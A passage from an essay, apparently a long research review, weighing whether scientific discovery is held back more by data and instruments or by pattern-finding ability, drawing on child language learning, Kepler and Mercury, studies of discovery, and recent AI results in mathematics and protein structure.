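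| Leading language models | Tens of trillions of tokens or more |

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition that began in 2023. Its organisers supply text that includes speech to children, conversations, film subtitles and simple books. Entrants train a model on it, and the organisers test whether the model has learned grammar and can understand language. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one way, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

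The winning models of 2023 outscored some models trained on trillions of words. A machine can therefore learn a great deal of grammar from as much text as a child encounters, and much of the data in ordinary training is unnecessary for that purpose. However, the winners trained on the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. In 2024 the organisers found a strong relationship between the computation an entry used and its score. For 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

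Imitating childhood more closely has not helped much. Many entrants in 2023 arranged the text from easy to hard, as a parent or a school might, but most of them gained little or nothing. A track with images was added in 2024, and no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models.

These tests also cover only part of what a child learns. A twelve-year-old can judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and can also follow the rules of an unfamiliar game, explain a joke and plan a trip to the shops. No BabyLM model comes close to this range of abilities. The models have narrowed the human advantage in learning grammar, but most of the advantage in using language remains.

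Vong, Wang and colleagues came closer to a child's actual experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and about two years. The model learned to match what adults said with what the camera recorded at the same moment. In the test, it had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". Across 22 words it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same pictures.

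The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so this is strong evidence that a simple method can learn the meanings of some words without built-in knowledge of language. But most of the test pictures came from the same child's surroundings. Accuracy was much nearer to chance on photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, whereas young children readily recognise a new ball in a new place.

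### Explaining the human advantage

One explanation is that people inherit the results of evolution, so one could count their ancestors' experience as training data. But the genome limits how much of that experience could pass to a child. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of roughly 750 megabytes, which is too little to store a large collection of examples.

Evolution could have stored a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions, such as that the world contains solid objects. Machines with the same method and assumptions might need as little data as people do, which supports the view that progress is limited more by the ability to find patterns. But evolution found them by trial and error over an enormous number of lives, so Reed's doubt remains about whether researchers could find such a method without a comparably broad set of problems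 to test it on. Sutskever's example of mathematics suggests that the inherited method is at least very general.

Another explanation is that word counts leave out most of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that by age four, a child's brain has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, comparable to all the text used to train a leading language model. On this account, people don't learn especially efficiently, and models lack the right kind of data.

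That estimate has the same weakness that titotal found in Yudkowsky's webcam example, because a child's view of a bedroom barely changes from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason without any of these bytes. They can still touch, hear and act on things, so their case is evidence against the importance of vision, but not against the importance of experiencing the physical world in general.

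Comparing a child's learning with a model's pretraining may also be a mistake. A trained model can learn from examples in its prompt, and it needs far fewer of them than training requires. One could instead compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together, and learning in the prompt with what an adult learns in an afternoon. By that comparison, Astra already learns some new games from less experience than people do.

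The comparison makes today's models look better than they are in one respect. A person who spends an afternoon on a game still remembers it the next week, and after a year in a job has skills that no set of notes could fully describe. What a model learns in its prompt is lost when the session ends unless some other system saves it. The difference between the two harnesses shows how much a partial loss of memory can hurt performance even within one game. The human advantage may therefore lie less in learning a lot from a few observations than in accumulating knowledge and skills over months and years, which no puzzle or short game tests.

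### Rediscovering known laws

A harder test of pattern-finding is to give a model ample data from a world whose laws are known and see whether it finds those laws. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their stars under Newton's law of gravity. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly.

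To test whether the model had also learned the law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model already represented the orbits in terms of forces, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that summarised the model's predictions of the force's strength. The search produced a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's. One included the sine of one divided by another sine. The same procedure did recover Newton's law when applied to a learner that had access to the true physical quantities.

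Data on more orbits would hardly have helped, since the model was already predicting them about as well as possible, and astronomers before Newton had data on only six planets. The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction is not enough to find patterns. However, it had no human participants, and Newton knew not only the positions of planets but also how objects fall on Earth, and he had Kepler's description of the orbits.

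*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later traced much of the failure to the training method. The researchers had the model predict positions as continuous numbers, where Vafa and colleagues had divided space into separate tokens, and they added noise to the training positions so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the force.

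The model improved without any new kind of observation, which supports the view that the ability to find patterns is the greater limit. But the researchers already knew Newton's laws, under which the present state alone determines what happens next, so they restricted the model to recent positions. A scientist facing an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so asking them to rediscover it would only test their memory. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters the laws of physics. For example, a force might weaken with a different power of the distance. The benchmark contains 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. In each task, a model chooses experiments, receives simulated results and proposes a formula. It succeeds if the formula is equivalent to the hidden one.

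The best models of 2025 could find many of the simpler laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complicated, and even a little noise in the measurements reduced it greatly. Noise would hamper any method, but another result suggests poor judgement. Stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run code, because they stopped exploring too early. They could have asked for better evidence, but instead spent their effort on fitting a formula that was only roughly right. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are probably out of date.

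### A model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would hold the evidence fixed better than most tests do. Physicists in 1911 already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein succeeded with this evidence, so we also know it was sufficient.

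A success would be strong evidence that models can find deep patterns without new instruments, but it would be hard to judge. A single stray page from a later textbook could reveal the answer, and researchers who know the theory might lead the model towards it with their questions. They would have to write the questions in advance and decide how complete a theory counts as success.

A failure would be even harder to interpret. In 2025 a group at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for historical research, including one trained only on text up to 1913. That model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Leading models train on hundreds of times as much text, and a small model with so little training would probably struggle with far easier physics. If such a model failed Hassabis's test, one side could blame its learning method and the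 other the shortage of training text. Researchers could test these explanations by training a second model on the same amount of modern text. If that model could follow and extend ordinary physics while the 1911 model made no progress towards relativity, a shortage of text would be a less convincing explanation.

### Concepts that nobody has supplied

General relativity required a new concept, since Einstein had to think of gravity as the shape of space and time. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. Text already divides the world into things people have found worth naming, such as "species" or "inflation". A model could become very good at combining these names without any practice at dividing up a field that nobody has described. Like the weaker version of Thomas's argument, this concerns what a model can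 find rather than what it can represent.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built precise abstractions, and that larger models will not produce such abstractions by themselves. They propose that people write these abstractions down, for instance as a map of how diseases, symptoms and drugs relate, and generate training examples from them. If they are right, most fields lack abstractions that people have to create but that a company could then buy as data.

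The evidence fits another explanation equally well. Mathematics and programming are also subjects in which a computer can easily check answers, so companies can use far more reinforcement learning there. ARC Prize lists such checking as one of two conditions for automating a field with today's reasoning models. The other is that the model already knows enough about the field. Separating the two explanations would require a field with precise abstractions but no easy way to check answers, or one with easily checked answers but imprecise abstractions.

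In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, nobody gave Astra a vocabulary for the games, though it could see immediately whether a level was complete. It made up a notation that worked, which is some evidence against a strict barrier. But the notation described rotations, lengths and positions, all concepts Astra had from its training, and the designers deliberately built the games from ideas familiar to any child.

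AlphaZero is a better counterexample. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched its network for concepts that do not appear in human play and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and then did better on other positions of the same kind. So a machine can form useful concepts that people lacked, at least when it learns from its own experience rather than from human descriptions.

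Genewein and colleagues expect that models might also get past a shortage of good text by generating their own experience in simulations and in the real world. A computer can simulate chess perfectly and play millions of games at almost no cost. But in a field such as cell biology, nobody yet knows the rules well enough to write the simulator, so a model would have to learn them from experiments.

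## History: when discoveries waited for instruments and when they waited for ideas

Astronomers in 1600, like cell biologists today, did not know the rules behind what they observed. Their records let us compare when the evidence became available with when somebody understood it.

### The orbit of Mars

In 1600 Johannes Kepler went to work for Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had spent more than two decades measuring the positions of planets. Tycho worked without a telescope, using large sighting instruments that included a quadrant (a quarter-circle marked in degrees) with a radius of about two metres. An arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, took up just over half a millimetre on its scale. His positions were usually accurate to one or two arcminutes, whereas Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer whose methods were still in use, had claimed no better than ten.

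Kepler began with a traditional model in which Mars moved around a circle with the Sun off centre. Its speed varied so that it would look constant from the equant, a point on the other side of the centre. After about seventy rounds of adjustment by hand, the model gave the planet's direction from the Sun to within about two arcminutes. But it put the Sun 0.113 of a radius from the centre, while the planet's height above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit implied a distance between 0.080 and 0.099. To fit this range, Kepler moved the centre to halfway between the Sun and the equant, but the directions were then wrong by up to eight arcminutes. Ptolemy could have attributed an error that size to his instruments, but Kepler trusted Tycho's too much to do the same, so he gave up the circle and by 1605 had arrived at the ellipse.

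The clue was small. In modern calculations, Kepler's adjusted circle departs from a planet's true motion by at most about *e*²/4 radians, where *e* measures how far the Sun is from the centre of the orbit. For Mars that is 7.5 arcminutes. For Jupiter it is only 2, about the limit of Tycho's accuracy, and for Venus far less than 1. Mercury's orbit departs more, but the planet is hard to observe because it stays close to the Sun.

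A better pattern-finder could have done little with Ptolemy's evidence. His book uses five observations of Mars. Three determine the three unknowns in his model of the planet's path, which leaves almost no data to check the model against. Averaging 25 readings with random errors of ten arcminutes would have reduced the error to two arcminutes, but Ptolemy's star positions also had systematic errors, which averaging does not remove.

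Tycho's observations were not enough either. He and his assistant Longomontanus had most of them before Kepler arrived, along with a model that predicted the planets' directions well. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram compares neural networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, since both approximate a curve by combining many standard pieces. In his example, a small network reproduced the curve it was trained on but failed to continue it correctly. Kepler's first model had a similar weakness. It predicted directions very well but got the distances wrong, and he discovered the error only because he tested the model on data he had not used to fit it.

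Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619, needed hardly any of this precision. Under this law, a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5. Nicolaus Copernicus had published fairly good relative distances in 1543, and astronomers already knew the periods. Calculating the power for each planet from those distances gives 1.46 for Mercury, 1.47 for Venus, 1.51 for Mars, 1.50 for Jupiter and 1.53 for Saturn. So the pattern was in the available data for 76 years before anyone published it. Some writers suspect that John Napier's logarithms, published in 1614, helped Kepler see it by giving him mathematics he had lacked, since logarithms turn a power law into a straight line.

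### The orbit of Mercury

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory predicted. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and Simon Newcomb later corrected it to about 43. Tycho Brahe, who worked before the telescope, could not have found it, because detecting it took telescopes, good clocks and a record of Mercury's passages across the Sun going back to 1697. But it was another 56 years before Albert Einstein explained the excess, in 1915.

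Astronomers proposed explanations in the meantime. Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, so he proposed another unseen planet, soon called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That fits Mercury's motion exactly, but it would also have added about 140 arcseconds a century to a similar motion in the Moon's orbit, which Ernest Brown's calculations ruled out in 1903.

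The strangest attempt came from Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, who assumed in 1898 that gravity travels at a finite speed. He arrived at the formula that Einstein would later derive. In each orbit, the closest point advances by

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where GM/c² is 1.48 km for the Sun, *a* is half the length of the orbit (57.9 million km) and *e* is 0.206. The result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Gerber worked backwards from Mercury's motion and found a speed for gravity close to that of light. But physicists could not make sense of his derivation, and those who later examined it found it faulty.

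A program that searched for formulas could have matched Mercury's motion in the 1890s, as people did without one. But nobody could tell from a single number which formula to believe. Einstein's theory was more convincing because he had built it from other facts, chiefly that all bodies fall alike and that light's speed does not depend on the observer's motion, and because it left no constant to adjust. Mercury was useful to him mainly as a test. An earlier version of his theory, which he checked with Michele Besso in 1913, gave only 18 arcseconds.

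The evidence was probably sufficient by 1905, when Einstein had special relativity, so a better pattern-finder might have found general relativity ten years sooner. The symmetry behind special relativity was already in the equations for electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1865, and an exceptional mind might have noticed it there and saved several decades. It is much harder to argue that a better pattern-finder could have saved all 56 years, because Maxwell's equations rested on experiments, some done only a few years before 1859. Most physicists also wanted new evidence before they accepted general relativity, and they got it in 1919, when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

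### Counting discoveries

Mars and Mercury are famous partly because they make such neat lessons, so these two cases cannot tell us whether discoveries more often waited for instruments or for ideas. *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, by Rickard, reproduces a passage from the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1997 book *Imagined Worlds* that attempts a count. Dyson counted six major revolutions driven by new concepts in the past five hundred years, apart from quantum mechanics, and called them "comparatively rare". He put the number driven by new tools at about twenty. He thought new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools lead to the discovery of new things that need explaining. Dyson blamed the philosopher Thomas Kuhn for the popular belief that new concepts drive most scientific revolutions, and claimed that Kuhn had relied on quantum mechanics alone. That is unfair to Kuhn,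 who also wrote at length about Copernicus, the chemistry of oxygen and the discovery of X-rays. Dyson gave no rule for what counts as a revolution, so his ratio is an informed impression.

The historian Derek de Solla Price had made a similar argument in the 1980s, that laboratory craft often comes before theory. Galileo saw moons around Jupiter when he pointed his telescopes at the sky, though he had not built them to test Copernicus. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of Michael Faraday, who found by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces a current. He could not have deduced this from Maxwell's equations because they did not exist yet.

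The most systematic evidence comes from *Redefining the scientific method* (Alexander Krauss, 2024), which covers 761 major discoveries. These are all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, plus 228 from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss read the main publication behind each discovery and recorded what its authors had done.

| What the publication reported | Share of the 761 discoveries |
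|---|---|
| Observation | 94% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 81% |
| An experiment | 75% |
| All three | 71% |
| Statistical methods | 62% |
| A "sophisticated" method or instrument | 100% |

Krauss concludes that modern discovery requires sophisticated tools, but he counts mathematics and statistics among them. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes therefore qualifies, although Penrose made no observations. With a definition that broad, it is not surprising that 100% of the discoveries used such tools. Krauss also does not compare the discoveries with ordinary papers, most of which also use statistics or laboratory equipment but report nothing remarkable.

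The classification also makes the study hard to use in this dispute. Statistics mostly helps people find patterns in observations, so someone who believes pattern-finding is the limit could cite the 62% as support. Krauss records what each publication did, so he accurately classes Einstein's 1905 work on the photoelectric effect as done without an experiment, even though Einstein was explaining other people's experiments. Readers cannot tell from the coding whether the evidence behind a discovery was new or decades old.

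His later work concentrates on new tools. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to the methods that opened them. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) analyses more than 3 million articles and argues that methods are a third pillar of progress, alongside theory and experiment. These studies are strong evidence that new methods are more than a minor factor. They are less useful for separating the effect of new instruments from that of new ways of reasoning, since "method" covers both.

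Others doubt that discoveries have a common cause. The microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Revolutionary Science*, examined several great discoveries, including germ theory and plate tectonics, and found origins as different as puzzle-solving, luck and the convergence of unrelated observations. *The discovery of archaea*, about a group of microbes that biologists had long taken for bacteria, likewise concludes that no single model fits every scientific advance. Even if Krauss had measured the average perfectly, it would be a poor guide to any particular field because the cases vary so much.

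### Simultaneous discovery

If several people make the same discovery independently at about the same time, the discovery may have depended less on their talent than on something they all had. Hosu used this idea to argue that somebody else would soon have done Planck's work. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that such advances become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and materials.

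In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that about one in six of the major discoveries he studied involved a reported moment of luck, but that these moments usually came soon after somebody built a new tool. He argues that other researchers with the same tool could have found the same thing. The discovery of sunspots fits his argument well. The telescope appeared in 1608, and by the end of 1611 at least four astronomers in different countries had seen sunspots through one.

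The means that independent discoverers share need not be an instrument, however. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently worked out a geometry in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately reached similar conclusions. None of them needed an observation that the ancient Greeks lacked.

Simultaneous discovery is also compatible with many missed opportunities. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases, and Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce a similar distribution. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. The number of apples that *k* people reach for is about 1,000/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718.

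| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Not included | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is good for discoveries made by up to four people. In Price's model nobody picks 368 of the apples, so more than a third of the discoveries within reach go unmade even though double discoveries are common. More searchers or better ones would make many of these discoveries without any new instrument. This is only a model, and nobody can count the discoveries that no one has made. But it does show that we can't conclude that people find whatever they have the means to find just because several people often find the same thing.

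Critics have also questioned the lists themselves. Kuhn studied a dozen people credited with discovering the conservation of energy between the 1830s and the 1850s, and found that they had said quite different things, which only later came to look like one discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that a label such as "the steamboat" can hide several distinct inventions. And according to the psychologist Dean Simonton, only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, while about a third were spread over ten years or more. When two people reach the same result a decade apart, that is only weak evidence that the result was inevitable when the first person reached it.

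### Where instruments come from

Even if most discoveries follow new instruments, people still have to think of the instruments. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, found that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were themselves methods or tools. He also found that the inventors of the ten tools later prizewinners used most had usually set out to overcome the limits of an existing tool. Ernst Ruska, for example, built an electron microscope because microscopes that use visible light can't show very small structures.

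Most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop at 2025 prices. The first particle accelerator cost Ernest Lawrence about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. Kary Mullis needed little more than a test tube, some reagents and a source of heat for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small sample of DNA millions of times. In the 1950s, biochemists had isolated the kind of enzyme it uses, and a paper from Gobind Khorana's laboratory had outlined a similar procedure in 1971, more than a decade before Mullis thought of his. Geneticists lacked PCR largely because nobody had seen how much they could do with what laboratories already had.

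This weakens the distinction between instruments and ideas. A better pattern-finder might have invented PCR years earlier, and every discovery that depended on it would have come sooner too. In Krauss's data, those discoveries would still count as the work of a tool. Evans, who reviewed Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) for *Nature*, concluded that AI systems would be most useful as designers of scientific tools.

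Some instruments cost much more. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015 with the LIGO observatory, whose detectors can register a change in length one ten-thousandth the width of a proton. Detecting the waves required decades of progress in lasers, mirrors and vacuum systems, and a great deal of money. A cleverer designer might have shortened the wait but could hardly have skipped those steps, which is Hosu's point about tools that need earlier tools. Krauss also admits that the methods we know about are those that were published. Thousands of inventors may have had ideas for cheap methods that did not work.

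### Evidence that nobody understood

Lists of great discoveries leave out observations that nobody explained, and they can hide how long an explanation took. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar calculated from starlight that certain molecules in space were at about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that the early universe should have left behind radiation at about 5 degrees. Apparently nobody connected this prediction with McKellar's temperature, which a standard 1950 textbook described as having "only a very restricted meaning".

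Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson then found the radiation by accident in 1965, as a persistent hiss in a sensitive radio antenna, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Someone who had read both McKellar's paper and Alpher and Herman's could have suspected that the radiation existed seventeen years earlier, but anyone who classifies the discovery from Penzias and Wilson's paper will credit the antenna. The antenna would still have been needed to confirm the suspicion, because a single odd temperature could have had other causes.

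The information scientist Don Swanson looked for such missed connections deliberately. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. Hardly anyone had cited both groups of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 gave the idea some support. He formed the hypothesis without any new data, but testing it required a trial.

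The value of better pattern-finding depends heavily on how many more connections like these remain to be found in published records, which nobody knows. Duraisamy argues that scientists often have the raw data to answer a deep question but cannot work through the enormous number of possible hypotheses. He thinks the bottleneck in particle physics has already shifted towards managing complexity. Amodei used the same field as his example of theorists with too few measurements. They may be describing different problems, since a detector can produce far more data than anyone can analyse and still not reach the energies at which the leading theories make different predictions.

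The Nobel sample is also biased towards experiment. The prize committees have long preferred results confirmed by observation, and Einstein won for the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. Theories that explained old data elegantly but took decades to confirm are less likely to appear in the sample, because the committees do not normally award the prize posthumously.

### From the sciences to AI research

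This history is hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason. Instruments have improved enormously since Tycho's time, while human brains have stayed much the same, so a study of that period can easily find discoveries that followed better instruments but none that followed a better brain. The nearest substitutes are improvements in how people reason, such as calculus, statistics and computer programs, and those had very large effects.

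AI research also differs from most of the sciences in Krauss's sample. An astronomer has to wait for Mars to come round again, but an AI researcher can run most experiments on a computer and record every number inside the network. Wolfram made a discovery through computer experiments in 1981, when he ran a whole family of very simple programs to see what they would do. He had expected simple rules to behave simply, but he found rule 30, the cellular automaton that the language models of Finzi and colleagues failed on. The discovery required a computer and a willingness to try every program in the family, but no new observation of nature.

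Measurement can still limit such research. If two training methods differ by less than the variation between random seeds, a researcher cannot tell them apart, just as Ptolemy could not have detected an eight-arcminute error. More runs would help, but they would not fix a faulty test. To find out whether a model can run a company, a researcher also needs some way to observe companies, so this research depends on the outside world as much as astronomy does.

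## AI in use: fields with cheap feedback and fields that need new measurements

Historians have no period in which minds improved while instruments stayed the same, but the past few years of AI come close. Similar learning methods have reached many fields at about the same time, and these fields differ greatly in how much data they have and how easy it is to check an answer. If data and checking are the bottleneck, AI should advance fastest where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. If pattern-finding is the bottleneck, better learning methods should also bring large gains in fields whose data has hardly changed.

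| Field | Existing records | How people check a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Centuries of published proofs | A computer or an expert reads the proof |
| Protein structure | Over 200,000 measured structures | Months of laboratory work |
| Weather | Decades of worldwide measurements | They wait a few days |
| Cells | Many observations, far fewer interventions | A new experiment |
| Robots and cars | Few recordings of robots at work | A trial in the real world |

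### Mathematics and code

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a test of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. When its top level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43. But nearly all of the improvement is real, since even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unanswerable, excluding them would raise the early score only to about 9%.

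Mathematicians gained no new instrument in those fourteen months, but a machine can mark answers in math, so companies can train models on the answers those models got right. Five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, a little below a group of children aged nine to twelve. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes much of the progress since then to math answers being either right or wrong.

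Code has the same advantage, since a programmer can test it by running it. In the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench, the test built from real software repairs, the best model fixed about 2% of the faults. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 81% of a subset that people had screened for fairness. The true improvement is smaller if, as Reed noted, maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass.

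Models have also begun to solve problems nobody had solved, though later than some of their makers claimed. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found published solutions that the keeper of a problem website had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured, by a factor that grows as a power of *n*. OpenAI reported that the model was general-purpose and that outside mathematicians checked the proof.

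The proof used known tools in an area where nobody seems to have applied them before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The case resembles Don Swanson's discovery about fish oil, where the relevant findings were already in print but nobody had connected them. The proof is good evidence that the ability to find patterns can limit progress in a field, though mathematics doesn't require observations.

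### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The model behind them began training on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and by 21 September the company credited it with resolving more than 100 long-standing problems. Published mathematics can hardly have changed in those weeks, so the gain must have come from training and computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

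The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published one family of results for every eleven problems, but this isn't a success rate, because the company published only what it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to list the failures too, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. A correct proof for any of those failed problems would have been as easy to check as the published proofs, so easy checking does not guarantee a solution.

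Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository's own count, which Infobae reported in late November. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

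Even the 42% needs further checking. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests, and that nobody had yet applied them systematically to the October release. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, he counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. All ten results in its earlier, much smaller August release came with complete Lean proofs, as Quartz (2026) reported.

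Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is more serious. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists mathematically. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves a weak form of existence which the official statement of the prize problem excludes. Woit could be right even if the code has no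 errors, because his objection is about which statement it proves.

The length of these proofs adds another difficulty. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers. The proof is too long for anyone to read. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. There are obstacles besides length. In late November a number theorist said he did not know whether anyone understood OpenAI's proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times.

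*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that the scarce input in mathematics is now human attention. In their view, a theorem joins mathematical knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and used it, and a flood of machine-written papers uses up the time they have for this. Their complaint fits the pattern of complementary inputs, where a large increase in one makes another the bottleneck. But machines are also taking over some of the checking. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that one company's AI agents translated a reference work of about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of checked code. Woit notes that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. It is unclear whether those explanations will give people the understanding that DeMillo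 and Lipton want.

### Protein structure

AI's most celebrated success in science came in biology, where, unlike in mathematics, results are hard to check and depend on observations. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Duraisamy estimates that measuring one structure by crystallography can take months and cost thousands of dollars. Biologists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971.

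DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released before May 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. It also used databases of more than two billion protein sequences, most of which came from reading DNA. These sequences give indirect evidence of a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match, so related proteins from different species tend to vary at both positions together.

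In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Every competitor could download the same archive, so the difference came mostly from the method, helped by DeepMind's computers and engineers.

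Many earlier programs estimated the distances between amino acids, then used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 used a single network to go from sequences to the positions of atoms, so training could use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step. The network also passed information repeatedly between the related sequences and its current estimate of which parts lie close together. DeepMind then had the system predict structures for about 350,000 sequences without known structures, and trained it again on the confident predictions. As with the network that learned from its own generated text, one can call this extra data or a better use of the old data.

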